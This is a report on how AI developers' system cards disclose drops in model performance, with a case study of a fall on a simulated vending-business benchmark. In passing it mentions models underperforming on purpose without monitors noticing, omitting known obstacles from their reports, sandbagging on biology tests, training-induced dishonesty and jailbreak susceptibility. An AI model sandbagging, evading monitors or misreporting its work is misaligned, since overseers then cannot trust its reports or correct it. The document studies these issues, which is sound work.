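# What AI developers' system cards report, and leave out, when a new model performs worse

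## System cards and what counts as a capability drop

A system card, which some developers call a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a new AI model. It covers what the model can do, which risks the developer tested for and what safeguards are in place. New models usually beat their predecessors on most tests and fall behind on a few. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, finished a simulated year of running a vending-machine business with $2,992 in the bank, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8.

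In this report, a capability drop means that a model scores lower on a test of ability than its predecessor, the earlier model in the same line. Developers more often write "regression", which they also use for safety tests, such as tests of whether a model resists malicious instructions hidden in a web page. The definition covers only the score, not whether the model has really lost something or whether a reader of the card would notice.

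### From two pages to three hundred

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a one- to two-page record for every released machine-learning model. It recommended splitting results by group, because a good average can hide poor performance for one group. Commercial face-recognition systems, for example, had performed badly on women with darker skin, and the fault was discovered only once the systems were in use. The paper's template also covers the model's version and how it differs from previous ones, so that readers can compare models and match known bugs to the right version. The template has no separate entry for results that got worse.

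The term "system card" came later. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with formalising it, on the argument that risk arises where data, model and product meet and that a description of the model alone will miss it. Anthropic's *Model reporting and information sharing*, a policy page from the time of Claude 2, committed the company to publishing a card with every future model.

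System cards have since grown much longer. The Opus 4.8 card of May 2026 runs to more than 240 pages. The card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, published less than two weeks later, has 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* by the blogger thezvi. A 300-page report has room for dozens of minor drops that a two-page record would have to omit, but few readers will find them.

### Who publishes cards and who relies on them

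OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards for their frontier models. Google prefers model cards, Microsoft writes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and many of Meta's 22 system cards explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Sidhpurwala and colleagues list these examples and complain that the lack of a common format confuses people comparing products. Reporting is even less complete for ordinary models. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites an analysis of a large number of model cards in which evaluation and limitation sections were often missing or incomplete.

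Developers are supposed to publish a system card when they release a model. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* quotes OpenAI describing its cards as a record of safety metrics at launch, but notes that developers' reports have sometimes come months late or never. Cards also change after publication. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after releasing it, changing which setting it listed as Fable 5's best in the vending simulation. OpenAI revised one section of its GPT-5.4 card seven weeks after launch. Citations of a card's figures should therefore include the version's date.

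Business customers are the most obvious readers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues describe how a company adopting an AI system can use the performance section to decide where a person must check the output, and the limitations section to decide what extra controls to build. An unreported drop matters most to these customers, because those who upgrade will tend to assume their old controls still suffice.

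Outside researchers also use system cards. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, part of an effort to score developers on openness, uses the Claude 4 system card to describe how Anthropic acquires training data. Official bodies use the cards too. In the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI answers questions about its testing by citing its GPT-4o and o1 system cards. Some laws now require developers to publish some of this information.

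### Where else a drop may appear

A launch post introduces a model to customers. In the post for Opus 4.8, Anthropic promised "a modest but tangible improvement" on the model's predecessor and explained the default settings. In the post for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic gave selected results and referred readers to the system card for the detailed suite of tests.

Anthropic's Risk Reports assess the overall risk from all its models and do not accompany every release, whereas a system card covers one new model and how it changes that assessment. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risk, requires it to publish a new analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A decline in ability, such as becoming worse at negotiating with suppliers, does not trigger this requirement, and a risk report would have little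 reason to mention it.

Anthropic also publishes short summaries of its cards on its Transparency Hub. Anthropic (2026) gives a good deal of space to safety tests, but under the heading for benchmarked capabilities it only refers readers to section 8 of the full card. So the summary for Claude Sonnet 5.5 records that the model did worse than Sonnet 5 on a test of honesty under pressure, but it would not show a drop on a coding or science benchmark.

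A product changelog records changes to a service after launch, such as a new default or a lower usage limit. A system card mostly describes the model at launch, so a performance drop caused by a later change of settings is more likely to appear in the changelog, if anywhere. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* hub partly joins the two by listing addenda and updates beside the cards, including an October 2026 update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

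### Terms for reading a score

Every score in a card depends on how the developer ran the test, and five terms cover most of the choices.

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. GPQA Diamond, for instance, consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions that experts in the field can answer and most other people cannot.
- A harness is the software around a model in a test or product, which supplies tools, memory, limits and instructions. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% working alone and 88.5% in a harness that let it direct copies of itself.
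- An effort level is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers or acts. Opus 4.8 runs at "high" unless the user chooses otherwise.
- A snapshot is a saved version of a model from one point in its training. Anthropic ran ProgramBench, in which a model must rebuild existing programs from scratch, on a near-final snapshot of Opus 4.8 and not on the released model.
- Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the full ability it has on a test. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the company reports trying various prompts and harnesses in its tests for dangerous abilities, and still treats the results as a lower bound.

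The Opus 4.8 card's standard configuration for results is the "max" effort level, two steps above the default, so customers who use the default get different performance from that shown in the summary table.

### Four reasons a new model can look worse

The simplest reason for a lower score is that the new model is worse at the task, when the developer tests both models in the same way. GPT-5.4's result on the hard version of HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations, is probably an example. It scored 40.1%, against 42.0% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI found that the newer model asks users for missing information much less often and lists this among its main weaknesses, but does not directly attribute the drop to it. A model can also get worse at one part of a skill while improving at another. On a version of HealthBench that scores only criteria doctors agree on, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6%,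 up from 94.5% for GPT-5.2.

A newer model can also score lower because the test changed, even if it has lost no capability. Opus 4.7's system card reported a score of 63.4% on Finance Agent, a benchmark of research in company filings, and Opus 4.8's card reported 53.9%. Between the two cards, Vals AI, the firm behind the benchmark, released a much harder version. Opus 4.7 scores only 51.5% on that version, so Opus 4.8 is slightly ahead.

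Some changes in how models are tested are harder to spot. Before testing Opus 4.8 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, Anthropic fixed a bug in a zoom tool and raised the limit on output per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens (fragments of words). It then re-ran its older models and concluded that it had been underreporting their performance. OpenAI takes its comparison figures from the latest version of each older model, so they may differ from those published at the model's launch. It gave the same warning in its GPT-5 card. The safest baseline is therefore the predecessor's scores in the new card, provided the developer ran both models under the same conditions.

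Users encounter a changed product as often as a changed model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, a wide range of biology questions triggered a fallback, which passes a request to a different and usually weaker model, in this case Opus 4.8. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) drew attention to another safeguard, which silently limited some answers about AI development. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and withdrew the policy after researchers protested. For the people affected, Fable 5 was a worse assistant than they would expect from its benchmark scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 illustrates the difference between product and model. The two are the same model in different configurations, and Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. The distinction is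 not always clear, though, because Anthropic ran the tests in the Opus 4.8 card with safeguards on unless it specified otherwise, and under that practice a stricter safeguard can also lower a benchmark score.

Finally, a lower score may be due to chance. Models' answers vary between runs, and any benchmark is only a sample of possible questions. On GPQA Diamond, Opus 4.8 scored 93.6% and Opus 4.7 scored 94.2%, a difference of about one question in 198. Cards now contain dozens of such comparisons, so a model that was slightly better at everything could still score below its predecessor on a few. OpenAI, for example, described GPT-5.4's "minor regressions" in one category of image-safety tests as having low statistical significance.

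### Four levels of disclosure

How openly a developer reports a drop is separate from what caused it. The levels below apply only to the system card; the launch post may report the same drop more or less openly.

| Level | What a reader of the card finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explained | The lower result and a reason for it | The vending business: Anthropic points to a change in Opus 4.8's training |
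| Stated without explanation | Text that gives both results or admits the fall, with no reason | CharXiv Reasoning, a test on scientific charts: 80.5% for Opus 4.8, 81.3% for Opus 4.7 |
| Visible only in a table | Two numbers that the reader must compare unaided | GPQA Diamond: the text gives only the new model's score |
| Absent | Nothing | A fall that only outside testers, users or another document bring to light |

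A developer's explanation for a drop may be wrong or incomplete. OpenAI tested how well a monitor could detect misbehaviour by reading GPT-5.4's written reasoning, and scores on two groups of tests, Anti-Scheming and Memory, were clearly lower than for the earlier GPT-5 Thinking. Staff read samples by hand and concluded that much of the fall probably came from mismatches between the monitor and the program that graded the answers, though for Memory they could not fully rule out a cause in the model. Most drops receive less explanation than this. But OpenAI also plans to leave both groups of tests out of future cards until it has repaired them, so until then readers will not be able to see whether scores rise or fall.

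A drop that appears only in a table can be more interesting than the headline result. Anthropic had each model attempt each of the 108 office and research tasks in the Toolathlon benchmark three times. In the text, it reports that the average success rate rose from 59.3% for Opus 4.7 to 59.9% for Opus 4.8. The table beneath shows that the share of tasks solved on all three attempts fell from 52.8% to 48.1%, or from 57 tasks to 52. A difference of five tasks may be due to chance, but this measure is more relevant to a customer who needs the same job done reliably every day, and Anthropic does not mention it in the text.

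The four levels do not capture how prominently a card reports a drop, which also matters. In the executive summary of the Opus 4.8 card, Anthropic openly reports that the model is somewhat less robust than its predecessor to attacks such as hidden instructions. On ability, it writes only that the model is superior "across nearly all evaluations", and the reader has to find the exceptions. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a safety centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, is more critical of the next card. It finds that Anthropic disclosed several safety regressions, but quietly and "beneath a reassuring headline", and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 shows comparable regressions.

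Absence is the hardest level to establish, because when a figure is missing, the score may have fallen, risen or never been measured. Short cards leave out good results as well as bad ones. The Simula researchers judged that, in the cards they reviewed, Anthropic gives more information on model comparisons than OpenAI and Google do. Readers would therefore find more drops in Anthropic's models even if all three developers' models got worse equally often.

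## What system cards include by convention

Most sections of a system card from Anthropic or OpenAI deal with safety. Anthropic's cards also report results on coding, science and office work, while OpenAI publishes such results in the launch post. Anyone looking for drops in capability therefore has to check a different document for each company.

### The newest cards from Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a post on the blog thezvi, goes through their system card in order. The card briefly describes training, then reports the tests under the Responsible Scaling Policy for biological threats and for the model's ability to work autonomously. The next sections cover cybersecurity, safeguards, agentic safety and alignment. The agentic safety section deals with influence campaigns and prompt injection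 (attacks by hidden instructions). The alignment section includes cheating during training, escapes from test environments, honesty, and tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

Ability benchmarks come later in Anthropic's cards. In the Fable 5 card of June 2026, they are in section 8, which has at least 17 numbered parts, some of them subdivided, since Anthropic's list of corrections refers to a section 8.17.9. The vending simulation is in 8.17.6.

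OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers dangerous capabilities near the front. OpenAI assesses them under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for catastrophic risk, which track three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, the assessment begins on page 71 of the PDF, after sections on model safety, robustness, health, hallucinations, alignment and monitorability (how easily people can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning).

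| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | GPT-6.2, November 2026 |
| Length | 319 pages for Fable 5 | More than 70 pages for GPT-6 Astra |
| Dangerous capabilities | Biology, autonomy, cybersecurity | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, self-improvement |
| Safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| Alignment tests | Yes, some by outside testers | Yes, some by outside testers |
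| Agentic tasks | Safety and ability | Safety in the card, computer-use scores in the launch post |
| General ability | A long section of benchmarks | Health and factual accuracy in the card, mathematics and science in the launch post |
| Predecessor's results | Beside many of the new results | Beside many of the new results |
| Changelog | Yes, in the Fable 5 card | Yes |

System cards can use similar headings for tests run under quite different conditions. To examine the model itself, OpenAI ran many of Astra's safety tests without the product's safeguards, whereas Anthropic left safeguards on by default when testing Opus 4.8.

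OpenAI reported results for one group of tests both with and without the instructions that tell a deployed model when to ask for approval. Staff put models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging and sales software, and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. Without the instructions, these occurred in 18.8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, and 3.4% for Astra. With the instructions, which users get by default, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so the gap between the models fell from about 15 percentage points to 5. The size of a drop in performance could also depend on the setup, and most tests appear with only one setup.

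In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it runs safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, because most use is at that setting, and capability assessments at the highest, to find the upper limit of what the model can do. Both choices make sense for safety, but if a model had become worse at ordinary work on the lowest setting and better on the highest, the capability results would show only the improvement.

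### Ability results outside the card

Before the Preparedness assessment, the Astra card reports results from two tests of everyday ability. The first is HealthBench, and the second checks whether the new model makes mistakes in conversations where people had flagged factual errors by earlier models.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports results for mathematics, science and computer use. Its opening paragraph gives scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar puzzles, without GPT-5.6 Sol's scores beside them. On OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer tasks, Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, against 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for Sol. These are large gains, and the FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 scores are so close to the maximum that there is little reason to suspect an unreported drop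 on those tests.

Launch posts also report results that combine the effects of the model and the product around it. OpenAI reports that Astra finishes tasks on Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, 1.9 times as fast as the existing GPT-5.6 Sol product, but part of that gain comes from a faster harness released on the same day. In this kind of comparison, a better harness could hide the fact that a new model is slower.

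Figures in the launch post and the system card do not always match. According to the launch post, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authorised target 48% of the time in a new test of how models react to very difficult or impossible tasks. The card gives 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort for what is probably the same test. Different effort levels may explain the gap, and Astra's figure is zero in both documents. Even so, quoting only one document would leave Sol's record at least incomplete.

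Anthropic also publishes a launch post with each model, in addition to the system card, which contains benchmarks. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports that the model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Achievements like these are good evidence of what a model can do, but they cannot show that it performs worse than its predecessor, because there is no earlier score to compare them with.

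OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* has headings on topics ranging from professional documents and web design to pricing, but none on limitations. A launch post is an advertisement, so OpenAI breaks no convention if it leaves out a disappointing ability score. If Anthropic leaves one out of section 8 of its system card, readers can at least compare the card with the previous one and notice that a test is missing.

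OpenAI includes capability results in some system cards. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, has a "Beneficial Capability Evaluations" section that covers medicinal chemistry, genomics and applied research. So OpenAI has no fixed rule limiting cards to safety, and it could add a similar section for its general models.

### Safety declines get a place in the summary

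Both developers report some safety declines prominently. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists seven points, the fifth of which is that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. In adversarial tests, Astra could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. The full card opens with the same seven points, so a reader who stops after two pages will still learn of the decline.

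Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI also lists regressions in the overview of its GPT-6.2 card. The model is less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on finished work. Mowshowitz, often a harsh critic of such documents, approves of OpenAI reporting the regressions plainly. In the summary of its Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic admits "a few minor regressions" from Sonnet 4.6 in how easily harmful system prompts can steer the model.

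Cards cover ability more briefly at the front. Anthropic opens the Fable 5.1 card by naming coding, knowledge work and problem-solving as areas of progress. The difference is understandable, since developers write cards mainly to justify releasing a model, and a weaker score on scientific charts has little bearing on that decision. A customer whose work involves reading charts would have the opposite priorities.

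### The choice of baseline

Developers choose which earlier models' scores to print, and the choice is often obvious. For Astra, OpenAI uses GPT-5.6 Sol in nearly every comparison, and the HealthBench table also includes GPT-5.5 and two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna.

A table comparing five models can still omit the one a reader needs to judge whether performance has fallen. GPT-5.4 scored 40.1% on the hard version of HealthBench in its own card. In the Astra card, GPT-5.5 scores 31.5, GPT-5.6 Sol 33.1 and Astra 36.6. The apparent sharp drop after GPT-5.4, and the partial recovery since, may reflect a change in scoring. The Astra figures include a correction for length, which takes points from answers of more than 2,000 characters and adds points to shorter ones, and OpenAI warns elsewhere in the card that graders and datasets change over time. Because the Astra card's table leaves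 out GPT-5.4, a reader cannot tell whether the later models are worse or the scoring is different.

Anthropic has several product lines, which makes it harder to choose a model for comparison. In the card for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, Anthropic calls the model an upgrade to Opus 4.8. For risk, it compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time, and concludes that Opus 5 is not more capable overall. Both comparisons are reasonable, but a customer moving from Opus 4.8 needs the first one, and the overall risk verdict does not help them.

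The baseline can also differ between tests of the same model. Anthropic had expert teams use Mythos 5.2 on difficult biology tasks, and graders estimated how long the same work would have taken without the model. The estimate was 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes from the card. In the launch post, Anthropic compares Mythos 5.2's speed with that of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 may well be the most recent model tested in the biology exercise, but the comparison with it doesn't show the change from Mythos 5.1.

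For dangerous capabilities, developers also give verdicts instead of comparisons. OpenAI decides whether a model reaches its "High" or "Critical" threshold in each area. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2's results fell slightly on the biological tests for the High level, though OpenAI still places the model at High. That verdict answers the safety question but doesn't show the fall in results. Mowshowitz thinks even a small fall deserves some attention, because sandbagging could be one cause.

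### Uncertainty

OpenAI reports uncertainty for some results but not others. The Astra card gives scores on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts with 95% confidence intervals, the ranges in which the true values plausibly lie given the sample size. In the section on image inputs, OpenAI writes that a regression on hateful content is not statistically significant. The remark helps readers see that the score fell and that chance could explain it.

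The HealthBench table has no intervals, although OpenAI considers the original benchmark close to a "noise ceiling", the point at which flaws in the test prevent further gains. On the version limited to criteria that doctors agree on, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both score 95.5 and GPT-5.5 scores 95.6, a difference that is almost certainly meaningless. Astra's 1.3-point lead over Sol on the main version is harder to judge. Without intervals, small gains look as reliable as large ones, and readers may mistake small falls for real losses.

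OpenAI is more careful when it describes uncertainty in words. Astra never attacked the forbidden targets in the test of difficult tasks described above, but OpenAI cautions that this does not show the model would respect every boundary in real use. OpenAI expanded caveats like this one six days after publication.

### Changelogs and retired tests

The Astra card's change log has six entries between 9 and 29 September. Two concern the wording and presentation of alignment results, and in one of these OpenAI removed a comparison plot "to reduce confusion". Another entry adds two models to the card.

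The entry most relevant to capability drops is from 22 September. OpenAI had tested Astra on HealthBench with a faulty configuration, and replaced the scores 19 days after launch. The entry does not give the old scores, so readers would need a saved copy of the original card to see whether Astra had first appeared worse than GPT-5.6 Sol, or better than it really was.

Anthropic's changelog for Fable 5 is more informative on this point. The entry on the vending simulation gives both the wrong setting and the right one. Anthropic also corrected figures in three sections where the label read "Mythos" instead of "Fable", which could have led readers to attribute results to the wrong configuration.

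Developers also change the tests themselves. Before the Astra card, OpenAI retired two prompt-injection tests. It named them, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", and explained that recent models had nearly perfect scores. Later in September it updated some of its alignment tests and added Astra's results on the new versions in an appendix. This is good practice because the next model's scores can then be compared with Astra's on the same tests. Without such a rerun, readers can't see whether the new model did worse, because the two models' scores come from different tests.

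### Models that share a card or have none

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro without its own system card. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card does not cover it, though customers could reasonably assume that a card for "GPT-5.4" would. Customers upgrading from an earlier Pro model therefore had no system card where OpenAI could have reported a drop in performance.

More often, OpenAI attaches a model to an existing card. On 22 September it added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to the Astra card in an appendix, and a week later it did the same for dots, a set of always-on agents that run on Astra. On 7 October OpenAI published a separate document for Sol and Luna, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). GPT-6.1 Terra has only OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October.

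An addendum can still be thorough. The one for GPT-6.1 Terra has sections on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and alignment, much like the main card. But the relevant results are hard to find. Between early September and mid-November, OpenAI published results for closely related models in two full cards, two appendices, an update and at least two addenda. A customer who uses one of the smaller models has to work out which document applies and which earlier one covers the right predecessor.

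Anthropic covers Fable and Mythos in one card because they are the same model with different safeguards. The card can serve both groups of customers as long as each figure is labelled with the configuration Anthropic tested. This labelling can easily go wrong, as the mislabelled Fable 5 figures show.

### Google, Meta and xAI

The other large developers emphasise different things. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documentation for five leading models, including Google's Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4.1 and Meta's Llama 4. Google describes training data, architecture, sustainability and safety tests in detail. xAI concentrates on refusals, resistance to attack, and knowledge that people could use for harm as well as good. Meta covers environmental footprint, safeguards and critical risks, and explains how to compress or fine-tune Llama 4, which other companies can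 download and modify.

In the same comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive safety tests and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card had the most detailed reporting. All five documents are from 2025, and newer cards from Anthropic and OpenAI show that much can change within a year. Mamirov and colleagues sorted the documents by topic but did not record whether each developer printed the predecessor's scores, reported uncertainty or kept a changelog, which are the features that matter most for finding a drop in performance.

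### What reviewers have scored

Reviews of many documents could show whether good reporting is common. The two reviews that assign scores both find large gaps, but neither scores how well the documents report capability drops.

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI systems from 2023 to 2025. Some came from developers, such as OpenAI's system card for o1, and others from outside testers, such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute. Each report received 0 (no information), 1 or 2 (comprehensive information) points on each of nine items. Three items cover a test's justification, assumptions and limitations. The other six cover who did the testing, what they tested, how they did it, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and whether anyone reviewed the work.

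The average was 0.86 out of 2. Reports scored highest on limitations (1.30), what the testers evaluated (1.25) and how they did it (1.15). They scored lowest on access and resources (0.35) and the selection and payment of testers (0.15). Averages ranged from 0.22, for reports by Mistral and on DeepSeek's R1, to 1.44, for Google's paper on Gemini 1.5. Google's four documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, so the developer is a poor guide to how complete a report will be.

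Staufer and colleagues scored how fully each report described the work, not the quality of the work itself. A report can get full marks for the item on outside review if it discloses that there was none and justifies this. The item closest to version changes covers what was tested, including whether testers plan to repeat the evaluation and when its results will go out of date. A developer could satisfy that item without reporting an older model's score. The weak results on access still matter, because a reader cannot judge a fall in performance between two models without knowing whether the testers had the same time, computing power and safeguards for both.

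Mamirov and colleagues used a larger sample and relied far less on human reading. Besides the five leading models, they analysed 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They counted 947 different section names across these documents. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and training under 38. This makes automatic comparison difficult, because a program that looks for a section called "Evaluation" will miss many results listed under other names.

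They then scored 50 models automatically. A program searched the public web for information on each checklist item, and three language models decided by majority vote whether the item was covered in detail, merely mentioned or absent. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored about 80%, while most developers scored below 60%. Across all the models, the most points were lost on deceptive behaviour, at 148 of a possible 200. Hallucinations lost 124 of 200 and child safety 116 of 200.

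These percentages have little to do with ability. The paper describes 23 subsections, though its published table lists 36 items, and none of the 36 is for results on ability benchmarks. The closest item to a record of what changed, "Model Version Progression", is worth 1% of the total. A developer could publish no ability scores and still receive 100%. It could also get the full percentage point for version history with an account that mentions only improvements. The search covers blog posts as well as cards, so information that counts toward a high score may not be in the card.

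The paper notes that the May 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index used information that developers supplied, whereas the paper's own search finds what any customer or regulator could find. The search works better than a questionnaire for checking whether companies disclose capability drops, because a decline that a company reveals only on request is no use to a customer deciding whether to upgrade.

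The Simula analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card comes closest to addressing the question, but it doesn't show how often developers report a fall in ability. It examines safety regressions in a handful of cards, and its conclusion is a judgement, not a score.

### The limits of counting sections

A checklist can show whether information is present, such as whether a card has a section on cybersecurity, whether the table includes a predecessor's score, or whether half the developers in a group give no confidence intervals. These facts are useful, and a reviewer can check them without the company's help.

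The fact that a system card includes a section is a weak guide to whether the section is accurate. For its first 19 days, the Astra card gave the wrong HealthBench numbers for the new model, in a detailed section that included comparison models and explained the scoring. A reviewer using a checklist of what the card should include would have given that section the same marks before and after the correction.

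Counting is even weaker evidence that a developer withheld something. To show selective reporting, a reviewer needs to know that the developer had a result and chose not to publish it. That knowledge has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from a former employee, an outside tester who was free to publish, or a later document from the developer that includes the missing figure.

Comparing the contents of successive cards reveals a little more. OpenAI's October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna includes tests called MentalHealthBench and Blocker Deception, which are not in the main contents of the Astra card from September. The comparison can also reveal tests that are in an earlier card but missing from a later one, and each of these is a reason to ask the developer for the score. Some omissions will have an innocent explanation, such as every model getting nearly full marks. Readers don't have to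 guess if the developer gives its reason at the time, as OpenAI did for its two prompt-injection tests.

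## A documented case: Claude Opus 4.8 and the simulated vending business

Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 at running a simulated vending business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company that built the test, published different explanations on the same day, 28 May 2026. Anthropic's is in the system card, and Andon Labs' is in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Readers can rarely check a developer's explanation of a drop against a second one, and here the comparison suggests that each company found part of the cause.

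### How Vending-Bench 2 works

Andon Labs released the first version of the test in February 2025. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the individual tasks as simple: ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Doing them sensibly over a run of more than 20 million tokens is hard, and every model tested had runs in which it stopped doing so. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Backlund and Petersson recall a run in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to close the business and, when its account was still charged the $2 daily fee, reported the charge to the FBI as cybercrime.

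In Vending-Bench 2, the agent starts with $500 and has to run a vending machine for a simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, pays for stock, fills the machine and sets prices. Sales vary with the price, the season and the weather. If the agent misses the daily fee for 10 days, it goes bankrupt.

Some suppliers cheat by quoting unreasonable prices, or by offering one deal and then switching to a worse one, and the agent cannot reverse a payment. Even honest suppliers may deliver late or go out of business, and customers sometimes demand refunds. Most of these details come from *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a machine-written summary of Andon Labs' page about the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, gives a shorter, consistent description.

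The score is the money in the bank at the end of the year, averaged over five runs per model, and has no upper limit. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would earn about $63,000, so even the best models are far from running the business well.

Memory is a large part of the difficulty. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but the agent's context window holds only about 69,000 tokens, according to the machine-written summary. When the window fills up, the harness compacts the history, shortening older material and discarding the detail. The agent can keep notes to make up for this. For comparison, Anthropic gave each helper model a 200,000-token window in some of its own search tests for Opus 4.8.

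Every model gets the same harness and instructions. Backlund and Petersson told Latent Space that they kept the harness simple to avoid favouring any model, but they accept that it may still happen to suit some models better than others. Anthropic notes in the card that Claude's own context-management tool was switched off because the test has its own system. A low score could therefore reflect a poor fit with the harness as well as poor business sense.

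### The size of the fall

Anthropic reports results at two effort levels.

| Effort level | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | 73% |
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | 27% |

Opus 4.7 earned 37% more with reasoning set to Max than to High, while Opus 4.8 earned 48% less. Earnings therefore fell less from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 at High than at Max. High is the default for Opus 4.8, so the smaller fall is probably closer to what most customers would have noticed.

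Opus 4.8's better result is below both Opus 4.7's worse result and the $7,204 that the machine-written summary lists for Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic's cheaper line. Andon Labs also reports that Opus 4.8 did much worse than the previous Opus and Sonnet models.

Anthropic gives a single balance for each setting, without a range or the number of runs. This matters because Backlund and Petersson found large differences between runs of the same model on the original test. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole fall at Max, given its size and the specific failures Andon Labs found, but it is harder to rule out for the gap at High.

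### What went wrong in the runs

Opus 4.8's most expensive failure was falling for scams. According to Andon Labs, it sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did. In one run it paid a supplier more than $9,000 for a "membership". If that run was one of the five behind the score at Max, that payment lowered the average by at least $1,800, more than a fifth of the gap between the two models.

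Opus 4.8 also negotiated poorly, accepting supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 paid. It often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". Andon Labs compares these failures to the behaviour of much weaker models.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a version of the benchmark in which several agents compete for the same customers, Opus 4.8 lost to both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Customers almost always buy the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 charged well above its competitors' price for a Coke and kept its price up after sales had stopped, reasoning about "premium positioning".

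Andon Labs also found a drop on Blueprint-Bench 2, which tests how well models understand room layouts. The capabilities section of Anthropic's card has no entry for this test or the Arena, so a customer who read only the card would know about one of the three poor results.

### Two explanations and the effect of effort

Anthropic explains the fall in section 6.2.5 of the card. It had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents, which try to exploit the model. Anthropic found that this training had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed it for Opus 4.8. In the simulation, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same bad behaviour, but it was easier to scam and worse at getting good deals.

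The result surprised Andon Labs, so it repeated the test at different effort levels. At Max, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as at High. Andon Labs' explanation is that the extra reasoning filled the context window faster, so the harness had to compact the history more than twice as often and the agent lost track of things sooner.

Anthropic's account fits the main symptoms. A model with no training against adversarial agents could easily be worse at spotting a fraudulent supplier, and one with no business training could be worse at bargaining. But the account does not explain why Max did worse than High. A missing skill should hurt performance at both levels, and there is no obvious reason more reasoning would increase the damage. It is also hard to see how losing business training would make a model worse at understanding rooms.

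The memory account explains the reversal. Opus 4.7 at Max used only about as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.8 at High. So Opus 4.7 could reason more at Max without filling its memory nearly as fast as Opus 4.8 did, and the extra reasoning could help.

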